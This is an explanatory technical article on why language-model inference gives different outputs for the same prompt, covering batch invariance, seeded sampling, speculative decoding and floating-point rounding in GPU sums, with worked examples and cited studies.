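# Determinism in AI inference: why the same prompt can give different answers, and what it costs to prevent it

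## What it means for a language model to be deterministic

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Running a trained model to get an answer is called inference. Inference is deterministic if the same request always gets the same answer. Chatbots often give different answers to the same question. Some of this variation is intentional, because the software picks each word partly at random. But answers can vary even after the user turns the randomness off.

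### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Software splits the prompt into tokens and gives each one a number. The model turns these numbers into long lists of values and passes them through a stack of layers. Modular's *How does LLM inference work* explains that the model then produces one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Computing the logits from the input tokens is called a forward pass. The layers contain the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that don't change during inference.

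The engine must still choose a token from the logits. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, which users know as "temperature 0", always takes the token with the highest logit. The usual alternative, sampling, turns the logits into probabilities and draws a token at random, with a seed (a starting number) to make the draws repeatable. Either way, the engine appends the chosen token to the text and runs another forward pass. A 500-token answer takes roughly 500 passes, and each pass depends on the tokens already chosen, so one changed token can change the rest of the answer.

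A language model answers a prompt in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. The engine stores intermediate results for every earlier token, called keys and values, in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Decode makes inefficient use of a GPU, the parallel chip that runs most models. Gordic points out in *Inside vLLM* that the chip has to load all of the model's weights just to compute one token.

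Servers get around this by processing many requests together in a batch, often from unrelated users, so that they don't have to load the weights separately for each request. In vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine, the batch can change at every step as finished requests leave and new ones join. The engine may mix one user's prefill with another's decode, or split a long prompt into chunks and process them over several steps. If a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, vLLM by default reuses the stored keys and values for that text. This is called prefix caching.

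On the GPU, each operation in the forward pass runs as a kernel, a small program for one job such as a matrix multiplication. Many kernels perform reductions, which combine many numbers into one, usually by adding them. A GPU can split a long sum among several processors and then add the partial sums. Because the computer rounds as it goes, a different split can change the last digits of the total. Standard kernels choose the split partly by batch size, as *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes.

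### What counts as an input

The output of this procedure is a function of its inputs, because the weights are fixed numbers, the forward pass is ordinary arithmetic, and the random draws follow from a seed. The dispute is over what counts as an input. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) ask whether people who say "same input, same output" include the type of hardware, the kernel versions and the other requests in the batch.

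A formula from Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *DETENT*, makes the options explicit:

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

Here y is the output, and the other letters stand for everything that can affect it:

- x is the prompt and s is the seed.
- M is the model, both its code and its weights.
- D is the deployment: the engine and its exact build, the type of GPU, and the way several GPUs divide the model among them.
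- T is a set of choices that the operator fixes before serving begins, such as the number of pieces into which a kernel splits a long sum.
- B is the state of the batch and cache at that moment: which other requests are running, which row of the batch this one occupies, and how much of its prompt was already in the prefix cache.

The user picks x and s, and the operator picks M, D and T. B depends mostly on traffic, and the user can't see it or request the same one again.

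Two people who type the same question into a chat window may not send the model the same input x, because the service may shorten a long conversation, insert policy text or add descriptions of tools before the model receives it. Microsoft calls the token sequence that reaches the model the "effective request" and treats it as the only input that matters for reproducibility.

A language model is deterministic for the user if, with the other five inputs fixed, replacing B with any other state B′ leaves y bitwise identical, meaning the same in every binary digit. Xin and colleagues call this batch invariance. Zhao and colleagues promise much the same for their system, and they break B down into the other requests, the position in the batch and the order of arrival.

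Determinism doesn't require greedy decoding, because the seed s is one of the inputs. According to vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance*, batch invariance makes output repeatable regardless of batch size or order, and the page's example uses temperature 0.7 with seed 42.

That detail matters for an objection from Joshi and colleagues, who hold that a language model represents a probability distribution over answers, not a function with one answer per prompt. They argue that engineers who insist on a single canonical answer lose sight of the model's uncertainty and of rare, dangerous outputs that only repeated sampling would reveal. This is a good argument against judging a model by greedy decoding alone, but a much weaker one against removing B. Joshi and colleagues define bitwise determinism so that it excludes sampling, but the formula above allows it. Engineers can hold everything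 else fixed and run many seeds to sample the distribution, and they can repeat every draw. Removing B would also serve another of the paper's aims, that variation in a model's answers should reflect its real uncertainty and not numerical noise, because B adds such noise.

Two alternative goals are still useful. Distributional reproducibility means that individual answers may differ but their frequencies stay stable. Many applications need only semantic stability, in which the wording may differ but the meaning stays the same.

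### Four statements that sound contradictory

In September 2025 Horace He, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, listed four statements about determinism that are all true at once. (Thinking Machines Lab is an AI company that Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded that year.) In paraphrase, with the reason for each:

1. *Some GPU kernels are nondeterministic.* A kernel can let its processors add their results to a shared total in whatever order they happen to finish, using so-called atomic operations. The order changes from run to run, and with it the rounding. The chipmaker NVIDIA offers this as the fastest setting in its library for sums.
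2. *The kernels in a language model's forward pass are deterministic.* They rarely use atomic additions. As a demonstration, the post gives a short program that multiplies the same two 2,048-by-2,048 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and checks that every result equals the first exactly.
3. *The server's forward pass is deterministic too.* Give it exactly the same batch in the same state and it returns the same bits. In the notation above, F really is a function, provided that B is among its inputs.
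4. *The server's users get nondeterministic results.* They repeat x and s, but B has changed in the meantime.

Suppose a user sends a prompt when the server is idle, then sends it again when the server processes it in a batch with 31 others. The server does a different computation each time, and could repeat either one exactly. The user can't tell that the computations differed, and sees only that the same prompt got two different answers.

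The post concludes that the main cause of nondeterminism is the varying load on the server, and that servers running on ordinary processors (CPUs) or on Google's TPU chips have the same problem. Before the post, a common explanation was that a GPU's thousands of parallel operations finish in an unpredictable order, which makes the rounding unpredictable. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025), who quotes the post's conclusion, wrote that he had been led to believe this explanation and found the case against it convincing. If the load determines the order in which numbers are added, engineers can try to make that order independent of the load instead of having to control randomness in the hardware.

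Load is most of B, but not all of it. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) lists both the prefix cache and changing batches as reasons why SGLang, another open-source engine, was not deterministic at temperature 0.

### Three grades of determinism

Guarantees of determinism differ in what they allow to change. NVIDIA's library for sums has a "run-to-run" setting, which guarantees the same bits for the same input on the same GPU, as long as the kernel has the same launch configuration (the way work is divided on the chip). Its stricter "GPU-to-GPU" setting gives the same total on different GPUs. These settings make sense for a single sum, but on a busy server the division of work can change from one step to the next, so a language model needs a guarantee between the two, one that holds on the same GPU even when the division of work changes.

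**Repeatable on one machine with the same batch** means that everything in the formula stays the same, including B. Ordinary engines largely manage this already, which is essentially the third of the four statements above. This can be enough for a researcher who runs a fixed set of prompts on her own GPU, but it is little help to a customer of a shared service, who cannot reproduce the batch.

A model is **repeatable under any load** if its output stays the same even when B changes. The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang are designed to meet this grade, as are the systems of Xin and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues.

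**Repeatable on other hardware.** Here D may also change, at least in part. Zhao and colleagues expressly exclude from their guarantee any change in GPU architecture, kernel version, number format or the number of GPUs sharing the model. Any of these changes can alter the arithmetic, even if the server handles only one request at a time.

### A formal definition

Engines had deterministic modes for about a year before anyone defined what such a mode should guarantee for the system as a whole. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, September 2026) gave the first definition, which belongs to the middle grade, repeatability under any load.

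A language model is deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state (the seed and whatever else the random choice depends on) produce bitwise identical logits and the same tokens at every output position that both runs reach. This definition assumes that the model's weights, the number formats and everything else about the platform and software that can affect a value stay fixed. The requests can come from any two runs of the server, and each can arrive when the server is in any state it can reach, idle or crowded, with anything in its cache. If one run gets further than the other, the shorter record of logits and tokens must match the beginning of the longer one.

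The definition compares logits as well as text, so two greedy runs that print the same sentence don't count as deterministic if their logits differ, even in the last digits. Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own scored answers, is one use that needs this strictness, because the training software uses the tokens' probabilities as well as the tokens.

The definition also doesn't mention batches or caches, so it covers every way a server might compute an answer. Qin and colleagues tested SGLang 0.5.19 in its deterministic mode, running Llama3.1-8B on one NVIDIA H200 GPU with attention kernels written in Triton, a language for GPU programs. (Attention is the operation that lets each token draw on earlier ones.) When they changed the batch, all 296 pairs of logits matched. They then had the engine decode an answer, fed the same text to a second engine as a prompt, and compared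 the logits at the same positions. Only 3 of 384 pairs matched. A server can also process text it has already generated as a prompt in normal operation, for instance if it runs short of memory, discards a half-finished request's KV cache and has to recompute it.

The batch-invariant mode of vLLM 0.28.0 passed all the tests on Llama3.1-8B but produced mismatches of every kind on Gemma3-4B. Qin and colleagues don't call these results bugs, since a mode may be adequate for its intended use without meeting their definition. Still, a setting labeled "deterministic" can work for one model and fail for another on the same machine.

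### What determinism does not give

A deterministic engine can be useless. Qin and colleagues give the extreme example of an engine that returns zero for every logit and always emits token number zero. This engine satisfies their definition, and so does one that accepts requests and never answers them, because the definition constrains only the outputs that appear.

Repeatability also doesn't make an answer more likely to be right. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat consistency as one component of reliability, separate from robustness, which includes coping with rephrased instructions, and predictability, which means that a system's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it will succeed. They argue that all of these are independent of capability. They score consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in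 which an agent succeeds at a task. An agent that always fails therefore scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, while an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0.

How much would exact repetition help with the errors that current models make? Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, provide some evidence. They put 544 questions that are easy for people to 18 models, six times each. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on a measure that requires four correct answers to each of the four variants. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Deterministic serving does nothing for those. The other half came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others. With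 a fixed seed, a deterministic engine would settle each of these one way or the other, and a question that the model answers correctly four times in six might well settle on the wrong answer. (Kelly and colleagues used each provider's default settings, so intentional sampling probably explains part of this variation.)

Determinism also applies only to identical prompts. A reworded question is a different x, and F may map it to a different answer, which the model will then give every time. The variants in this benchmark are not strict paraphrases, since Kelly and colleagues renamed things, reordered clauses or changed the layout of an image, and sometimes the correct answer changed too. The variants were meant to be equally hard, but the errors were unevenly spread among them. When one of the top 12 models made any errors in a family of four variants, it usually made them all on one variant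 and solved the other three on every try. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models made errors on the same variant, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three variants together produced 11 wrong answers.

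## Random choice of the next token, and how a seed fixes it

Engineers add one source of variation on purpose. Unless the user asks for greedy decoding, the engine draws each token at random, giving tokens with higher logits a higher probability. The seed s in the formula above is supposed to make these draws repeatable, but on a shared server it often fails to, for reasons unrelated to the model's arithmetic.

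### Softmax, temperature and top-p

The engine turns logits into probabilities with the softmax formula:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the prompt is "The sky is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens:

| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
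|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| clear | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| gray | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

At T = 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, so the probability of "blue" is 7.39 / 11.11, or 66.5%. At T = 0.5 every logit doubles before the engine takes the exponential, which gives 54.60, 7.39 and 1. "Blue" goes from 2.7 times as likely as "clear" to 7.4 times as likely. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the leading token more likely, while raising it brings the probabilities closer together.

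Many users also set top-p, which removes unlikely tokens before the draw. The engine keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The sampling code of vLLM sorts the tokens, adds up their probabilities from the least likely upward, and deletes tokens for as long as the total is no more than 1 − p. It always keeps at least one. With p = 0.85 and T = 1, this deletes "gray" and leaves "blue" and "clear" with 73.1% and 26.9%. At T = 0.5 "blue" alone exceeds 0.85, so there is nothing left to draw. (A related setting, top-k, simply keeps the k tokens with the highest logits.)

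At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, but the leading token's probability approaches 1 as T approaches 0, so engines treat temperature 0 as greedy decoding and skip the random draw. If two tokens tie for the highest logit, softmax would give them equal probabilities, so a greedy sampler needs a rule for choosing between them. One Rust sampler, whose code appears on docs.rs, goes through the vocabulary in order and replaces its current best token only if it finds a strictly larger logit. A tie therefore goes to the token with the lowest number, which is an arbitrary rule but gives the same result every time.

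### What a seed does

The random numbers come from a pseudo-random generator, which uses ordinary arithmetic to turn a seed into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence.

The most direct way to use such a number is to lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and take the token whose stretch contains the number. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this method inverse transform sampling. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) demonstrates repeatable draws without any AI model, using four tokens with probabilities 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. Their stretches end at 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 and 1. If the generator produces 0.55, 0.07 and 0.83, the sampler picks the third, first and fourth tokens, and it will pick them again whenever someone restarts the generator with the same seed. The same work repeats the demonstration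 with two copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. With matching seeds, the copies can write identical text even though they sample every token.

A seed reproduces the same choices only if both runs use the same number of draws in the same order. If something else uses the 0.55, the sampler gets the next draw, 0.07, and picks the first token instead of the third.

### Why a seed fails on a shared server

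Servers often break this condition because drawing random numbers for the whole batch at once is faster. NVIDIA's *core.inference.sampling.torch_sampling*, a module in the company's Megatron software, groups requests that have the same temperature, top-k and top-p, and draws each group's tokens together from a shared generator. Each request's random number then depends on its row and on how many draws other requests have already taken. The module uses torch.multinomial, PyTorch's standard sampling function, which LMSYS describes as inherently nondeterministic under batching.

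A fixed seed for the whole engine doesn't do much to make answers repeatable. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, the engine-wide seed is 0 by default, partly because separate worker processes sometimes have to sample the same tokens. The engine therefore starts with the same sequence of random numbers after every restart, but which request gets which numbers depends on the live traffic.

Even a separate seed for each request may not make the random choices repeatable. FlashInfer, a library of GPU kernels that vLLM and SGLang can use, has samplers that accept one seed per row of the batch. They use a generator called Philox, which also takes the row number as an input, so the same seed gives different random numbers in row 3 and row 7. FlashInfer's documentation includes a warning about this and describes an older fault, since corrected, in which the samplers ignored every seed except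 the first.

### Tying the random numbers to the request

The repair begins with a different way of drawing, the Gumbel-max rule:

1. Compute a pseudo-random number u_i between 0 and 1 for every token i in the vocabulary.
2. Turn each one into noise, g_i = −log(−log u_i).
3. Add the noise to the scaled logit, which gives z_i / T + g_i.
4. Take the token with the largest result.

The noise follows the Gumbel distribution. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) defines this as the distribution in which a value is at most x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). Setting that probability equal to u and solving for x gives the expression in step 2.

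This rule picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. One way to see why is to treat −log u_i as a random waiting time. The token with the largest result in step 4 is the one whose waiting time is shortest after it is divided by exp(z_i / T). The tokens therefore act like random alarm clocks, where clock i rings at an average rate of exp(z_i / T). The probability that clock i rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula.

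For the three tokens above, suppose the seed gives the random numbers 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. The noise is then −0.48, 1.50 and 0.37. At T = 1 the results are 1.52 for "blue", 2.50 for "clear" and 0.37 for "gray", so the engine writes "clear". At T = 0.5 the same noise gives 3.52, 3.50 and 0.37, so the engine writes "blue".

The rule suits GPUs because they can compute each token's result independently. The sampler doesn't need a sorted list or a running total of probabilities. *FlashSampling* (2026) points out that the sampler doesn't need the softmax either, only the largest result so far and its position. Repeatability depends on where the numbers u_i come from, and engines tie them to the request in two ways.

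SGLang computes its random numbers with a hash function, which turns its inputs into a number and keeps no state between calls. Its function `multinomial_with_seed` replaces `torch.multinomial` and generates Gumbel noise from a seeded hash, so other requests don't affect the random numbers a request gets. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explains that a request's seed takes effect even outside deterministic mode. In deterministic mode, requests without a seed use 42, so anyone who wants several different answers to one prompt has to supply a different seed for each.

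The other way is to give each request its own random number generator. vLLM first fills in noise for the entire batch, then goes through the seeded requests one by one and overwrites their noise with numbers from their own generators. This can be slow, according to a comment in the code. CoRun, the system of Zhao and colleagues, attaches the generator's state to the request, so the state moves with the request when it changes slots in the batch. The dummy entries that CoRun uses to fill out a batch never use a real request's numbers. If the logits and the request's random numbers are the same at every step, the request produces the same text.

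Zhao and colleagues tested this in August 2026 on three large models with vLLM 0.25.0. They ran 32 prompts per model at temperature 0.6 with seed 42, each first alone and then in a batch of 32, and every token and its log probability matched. But the test covered at most eight tokens per answer, so a rare mismatch had few chances to appear.

All of this assumes identical logits. In the example at T = 0.5, "blue" beat "clear" by only 0.024, so lowering the logit of "blue" by 0.013 would have changed the answer with the same seed. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, compared tokens from one machine with those that a second machine would have chosen using the same seed, and found that over 98% matched despite numerical noise. The second machine followed the first one's text throughout, so one mismatch could not lead to others. Even so, if each token had an independent 1% chance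 of differing, fewer than one in a hundred 500-token answers would be the same from start to finish.

### When a neighbor's settings change the answer

A seeded request can also change the sampling code used for the other requests in its batch. As of November 2026, vLLM on NVIDIA GPUs can use FlashInfer's fast sampler for requests with top-k or top-p, but that sampler doesn't support a separate random generator for each request. If any request in the batch has a seed, vLLM switches the whole batch to a slower PyTorch routine. The two routines sample from the same probabilities but may pick different tokens. This doesn't affect the seeded request, which always triggers the switch and so always uses the PyTorch routine. Only the unseeded requests in the batch can get different tokens, and they have no guarantee of repeatable output.

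In SGLang, other requests in the batch could change a seeded request's output. Xin and colleagues (November 2026) tested seeded rollouts, the answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning, in a 2026 development version of the engine with deterministic mode on. The rollouts stayed the same when every request in the batch sampled with temperature alone, but changed in all 20 test cases where one neighboring request used greedy decoding or top-p. This would be consistent with the engine picking one sampling routine for the whole batch based on the batch's mix of settings.

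The same deterministic mode passed all their batch-invariance tests at temperature 0, so the fault was probably in the sampler rather than the forward pass. Tests that compare only logits, like those Qin and colleagues ran on SGLang, can't detect this kind of fault.

Xin and colleagues avoid the problem in their system, DETENT, by fixing seeded temperature sampling in advance and refusing requests for anything else. Users therefore can't use top-p or greedy decoding on the same server. With this restriction, 512 rollouts at temperature 1, on problems from the grade-school math benchmark GSM8K, were bit-for-bit identical when rerun in different batches and with different cache states. This held for each of three models, the largest of which was Llama-3.1-70B on four H100 GPUs.

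### Speculative decoding

Many servers speed up decoding by letting a small, cheap model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single forward pass. This is speculative decoding, and it needs extra random numbers. The server draws each drafted token x from the small model's probabilities and accepts it with probability

min(1, p_target(x) / p_draft(x))

where p_target is the large model's probability and p_draft the small model's. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives more probability than the small one, in proportion to the difference. Suppose the small model gives "clear" a probability of 30%, while the large model gives it 24.5% as in the table. If the small model drafts "clear", the server keeps it about 82% of the time.

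With exact arithmetic, the final tokens follow the large model's probabilities, whatever the small model proposes. But the acceptance test compares a random number with a ratio of two computed probabilities, so a slight change in the logits can change the result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) reports a test in which the large model was also the drafting model. The ratio should then always be 1 and the server should accept every drafted token, but it rejected 0.7% of them because of rounding. A rejection also requires another random draw, so if the request's generator runs in sequence, one changed decision can change which random number each later step uses.

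Sellers and researchers often call speculative decoding "lossless", and *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) notes that the method's inventors described its outputs as identical to the large model's own. The claim holds up much better for probabilities than for text. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) compared about 9,200 tokens sampled with speculation at temperature 1 with as many sampled without it, and found no detectable difference in how often each token appeared. But *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference* (Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets, 2026) tested 1,190 prompts on Orthrus, a model that drafts and checks its own tokens. In the common 16-bit number format BF16, only 45% of the answers exactly matched the text from ordinary decoding.

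### Temperature 0 is neither necessary nor sufficient

Xin and colleagues' rollouts repeated exactly at temperature 1, which confirms that determinism doesn't require temperature 0. Temperature 0 also doesn't guarantee determinism, because two close logits can swap order between runs.

*Lossless but Not Free* reports that processing the last five tokens of a text together instead of one at a time shifted a compressed model's logits by up to about 0.1 on Metal, Apple's software for running programs on its GPUs. That was enough to change the greedy choice where the top two tokens' probabilities were less than 0.6 percentage points apart. With 32-bit numbers on an ordinary processor, the logits did not depend on how many tokens the machine processed together.

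Batching can change a greedy answer on a standard server engine too. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of one prompt on Qwen3-8B, using greedy decoding in vLLM 0.11.0. The prompt ran alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies of itself, and among 128 mixed requests. In the batch of 8, the answer diverged at token 58 from the one the prompt got alone, while in the three larger batches it stayed the same. One prompt can't show how often this happens, but the result shows that a smaller batch can change the answer when larger ones don't.

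## Rounding error and the order of additions

Fixing the seed reproduces an answer only if the logits are also the same, and on a busy server they often aren't. The differences begin with rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so it rounds after almost every addition, and the total of a long sum depends on the order of the terms. In some GPU programs, that order changes because the processors finish at unpredictable times. This is also the common explanation for varying answers from language models, but it hardly ever happens when a model answers a prompt.

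### How a computer stores a number

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base 2. It has a sign, an exponent and a fraction, and its value is

(−1)^sign × 2^exponent × 1.fraction

A white paper by NVIDIA gives −192 as an example. The sign is negative, the exponent is 7 and the last factor is 1.5, because 2⁷ × 1.5 = 192. The digit before the point is always 1, so the computer doesn't store it. (Zero, infinity and a few other special values have codes of their own.)

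The number of fraction bits determines how close together the values lie. With 7 fraction bits, there are 128 evenly spaced values from 1 up to 2, 128 from 2 up to 4, and 128 from 256 up to 512, so the gap between neighboring values doubles each time the exponent goes up by one.

Three formats matter most for language models:

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Gap just above 1 | Gap just above 256 | Unit roundoff u |
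|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 | 0.00003 | 2⁻²⁴, about 0.00000006 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 10³⁸ | 0.008 | 2 | 2⁻⁸, about 0.004 |

The unit roundoff u is the largest error that one rounding can cause, as a fraction of the number being rounded. *Sharper and smaller error bounds for low precision scientific computing* (Mary, 2019) lists u for each format.

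FP16 and BF16 take half the memory of FP32, but they divide their 16 bits differently between exponent and fraction. Google designed BF16 for neural networks, which tolerate a short fraction much better than a narrow range of exponents. According to Higham (2020), in *What is bfloat16 arithmetic*, the format contains only about 65,000 numbers and has a precision of about three decimal digits. The gaps between these numbers widen as the numbers get larger. For example, the BF16 numbers on either side of 65,536 are 65,280 and 66,048.

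### Why the order matters

Between 256 and 512, BF16 has only the even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 falls exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties picks the neighbor whose last fraction bit is 0, which is 256. So

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

In ordinary arithmetic the brackets make no difference, a property that mathematicians call associativity. Floating-point addition doesn't have it.

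Longer sums can produce much larger errors. If a program adds 1,024 ones in BF16 one at a time, the total stops at 256, because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. If it adds the ones in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, it gets exactly 1,024.

Rounding is deterministic because the IEEE 754 standard fixes the result of each addition for a given format and rounding rule. NVIDIA's white paper gives an example of three FP32 numbers whose total differs in the last bit depending on which two are added first. Any processor that follows the standard, CPU or GPU, will get the same total for each order. Rounding can therefore make two runs differ only if they carry out different steps.

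Results also depend on whether a multiplication and an addition are rounded separately or together. Many chips offer a fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers, adds a third and rounds once, at the end. With five significant digits and x = 1.0008, a fused operation computes x² − 1 as 0.0016006, while a separate multiplication and subtraction give 0.0016. Programmers and compilers normally make this choice before the program runs, so it doesn't explain why the same program would give two answers.

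### How large the error can get

The standard bound for a sum of n terms is

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ (n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

Jeannerod and Rump (2013), in *Improved error bounds for inner products in floating-point arithmetic*, proved that this bound holds for every order of addition. They also proved a bound for dot products, in which the computer multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the products. Its factor is n instead of n − 1 because the multiplications also introduce rounding errors. Two orders can have errors in opposite directions, so their totals can differ by up to twice the bound.

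A matrix multiplication consists of dot products, which in a language model often have thousands of terms. For 4,096 terms, n × u is 16 in BF16, 2 in FP16 and about 0.00024 in FP32. The BF16 bound allows an error of 16 times the combined size of the products, so it doesn't guarantee even the sign of the result. The FP32 bound is much tighter, but the error can still be large relative to the result when large positive and negative products nearly cancel. If the products have a combined size of 1,000 and add up to 1, the bound allows an error of 0.24.

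Real errors are usually far smaller. Higham (2021), in *Can we solve linear algebra problems at extreme scale and low precisions*, notes that long dot products in 16-bit formats work in practice even where the bound promises nothing, and gives several reasons:

- Some roundings go up and others down, so the errors partly cancel. Under reasonable assumptions the likely error grows with the square root of n, which is 64 for 4,096 terms.
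- Programs usually add the terms in blocks and then add the block totals, so each term goes through fewer roundings. If a program adds in pairs all the way, the factor n in the bound falls to about log₂ n, or 13 for this dot product.
- The hardware can keep the running total in a more precise format than the inputs.

GPUs take the last of these precautions. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how an NVIDIA GPU multiplies BF16 numbers, adds the products in FP32, and rounds the total back to BF16 when it stores the result. The final rounding removes most of the small differences between one order of addition and another, but occasionally it magnifies one. For example, an FP32 total of exactly 257 rounds to 256 in BF16, but the next FP32 number up, about 257.00003, rounds to 258, so the smallest possible difference between FP32 numbers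 at this size becomes 65,536 times larger.

### Why a GPU divides a sum

An H100 GPU has 132 processors, and a kernel is fast only if it keeps most of them busy. When a matrix product has many outputs, the kernel can give each processor its own share of them, so no two processors need to work on the same sum. This leaves processors idle when there are few outputs and each is a long sum, as often happens when a server decodes for a single user. For example, if a layer has 4,096 outputs and each processor takes 128 of them, only 32 of the 132 processors are busy. The kernel can use 128 processors by cutting every sum into four pieces, but then it has to add the four partial sums for each output. This method is called split-K because programmers use K for the length of the sums.

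Splitting a sum into parts also reduces the number of steps that must be done in sequence. Adding 4,096 numbers one at a time takes 4,095 steps, but adding them repeatedly in pairs takes 12 rounds if there are enough processors to do all the additions in a round at once.

The way a sum is divided determines where the brackets go. For four products, NVIDIA's white paper compares ((p₁ + p₂) + p₃) + p₄, which one processor computes in a simple loop, with (p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄), which two processors can share. Changing the number of threads, the parallel strands of work within a kernel, also changes where the brackets go.

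### Fixed trees and atomic additions

A kernel can combine partial sums from several processors in an order that the programmer set in advance. NVIDIA's library for sums uses a fixed tree by default. Each thread adds its own numbers, small groups of threads combine their totals, larger blocks combine those, and a second kernel adds the block totals. If one block finishes early, its total stays in memory until the second kernel adds it, so timing can't affect the result.

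With atomic additions, by contrast, numbers are added in the order the processors finish. The hardware only ensures that no two additions collide. If three processors hold the BF16 numbers 256, 1 and 1, the total is 258 if the 256 arrives last and 256 otherwise. The order of arrival depends on which threads are waiting for memory, what is in the chip's caches, and whether the chip has slowed down because it is hot. Programmers accept this variation because atomic additions take only a few lines of code and can finish the job in one kernel, which saves the most time on short sums.

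*Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier et al., 2024) compares six ways to add a list of numbers on a GPU. Only the two that used atomic additions on floating-point numbers were nondeterministic. Some of the deterministic methods also use an atomic operation, but only to count how many blocks have finished. The last block to finish then adds all the partial sums in a fixed order, so the total is the same whichever block finishes last.

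Timing can also change the result of a sum on an ordinary processor. In one test, an unordered parallel sum gave five different totals in ten runs, while a version that forced the order gave the same total every time. The totals differed only around the sixteenth significant digit, because the numbers were 64-bit. In a separate test, shuffling lists of a million random 64-bit numbers changed the total by up to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Even differences this small can matter in science. The quantum simulation program CP2K, for example, has correctness tests with tolerances as small as 10⁻¹⁴.

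### Testing the common explanation

Chance timing can therefore change a sum. In a post for Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He uses the name "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis for the claim that this also explains why language models' answers vary. He quotes an example of the claim from a preprint later published as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. In that paper, the answers changed when the researchers changed the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version. Each of these can alter the computation itself, so chance timing isn't needed to explain the results.

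If the hypothesis is right, repeating the same calculation on the same GPU should sometimes give different bits. In He's test, 1,000 repetitions of one product of random BF16 matrices all gave the same bits. Each product has about 4.2 million entries, and each entry is a sum of 2,048 terms, so the test included over four billion sums that a random order of additions could have changed.

This is strong evidence about one kind of matrix product. But with millions of outputs, a GPU can keep every processor busy without splitting any sums, so the test probably doesn't cover split-K. Split-K kernels may or may not be deterministic. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, describe the classic version as a race, in which processors add their partial sums atomically, and use a fixed order in their own kernels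 instead. PyTorch, the software in He's test, normally relies on NVIDIA's matrix library. According to the library's manual, NVIDIA's *cuBLAS* (2026), some routines split long sums to keep the GPU busy but add the pieces deterministically.

In the same manual, NVIDIA guarantees that one version of the library will produce identical bits on every run on GPUs with the same architecture and number of processors, with a few exceptions. Some routines have an optional faster mode that uses atomic additions, so its results can vary. A program that sends work to the GPU through several queues at once can also get different results, because the library may choose a different internal method. Programmers can prevent this by giving each queue its own working memory.

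Thinking Machines Lab also found little need for atomic additions in the rest of the forward pass, outside matrix products. Most kernels have enough separate outputs to keep the GPU busy, and the others can combine partial sums in a fixed order with little loss of speed. The main exception among common language-model operations is the backward pass of FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, which is needed only for training. A popular version of that backward pass avoids atomic additions but does 40% more arithmetic.

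### Whole models, and the exceptions

Cankaya, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, checked this on complete models in June 2026. The tests ran unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, with no determinism settings, on rented NVIDIA GPUs, with prompts typically 10,000 tokens long. Repeated runs gave bitwise identical results as long as they used the same type of GPU, software versions, number format, division of the model among GPUs and batch size. Two A100 cards from different hosting companies also gave the same results. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, gave identical log probabilities on repeated runs even with contexts of about 120,000 tokens.

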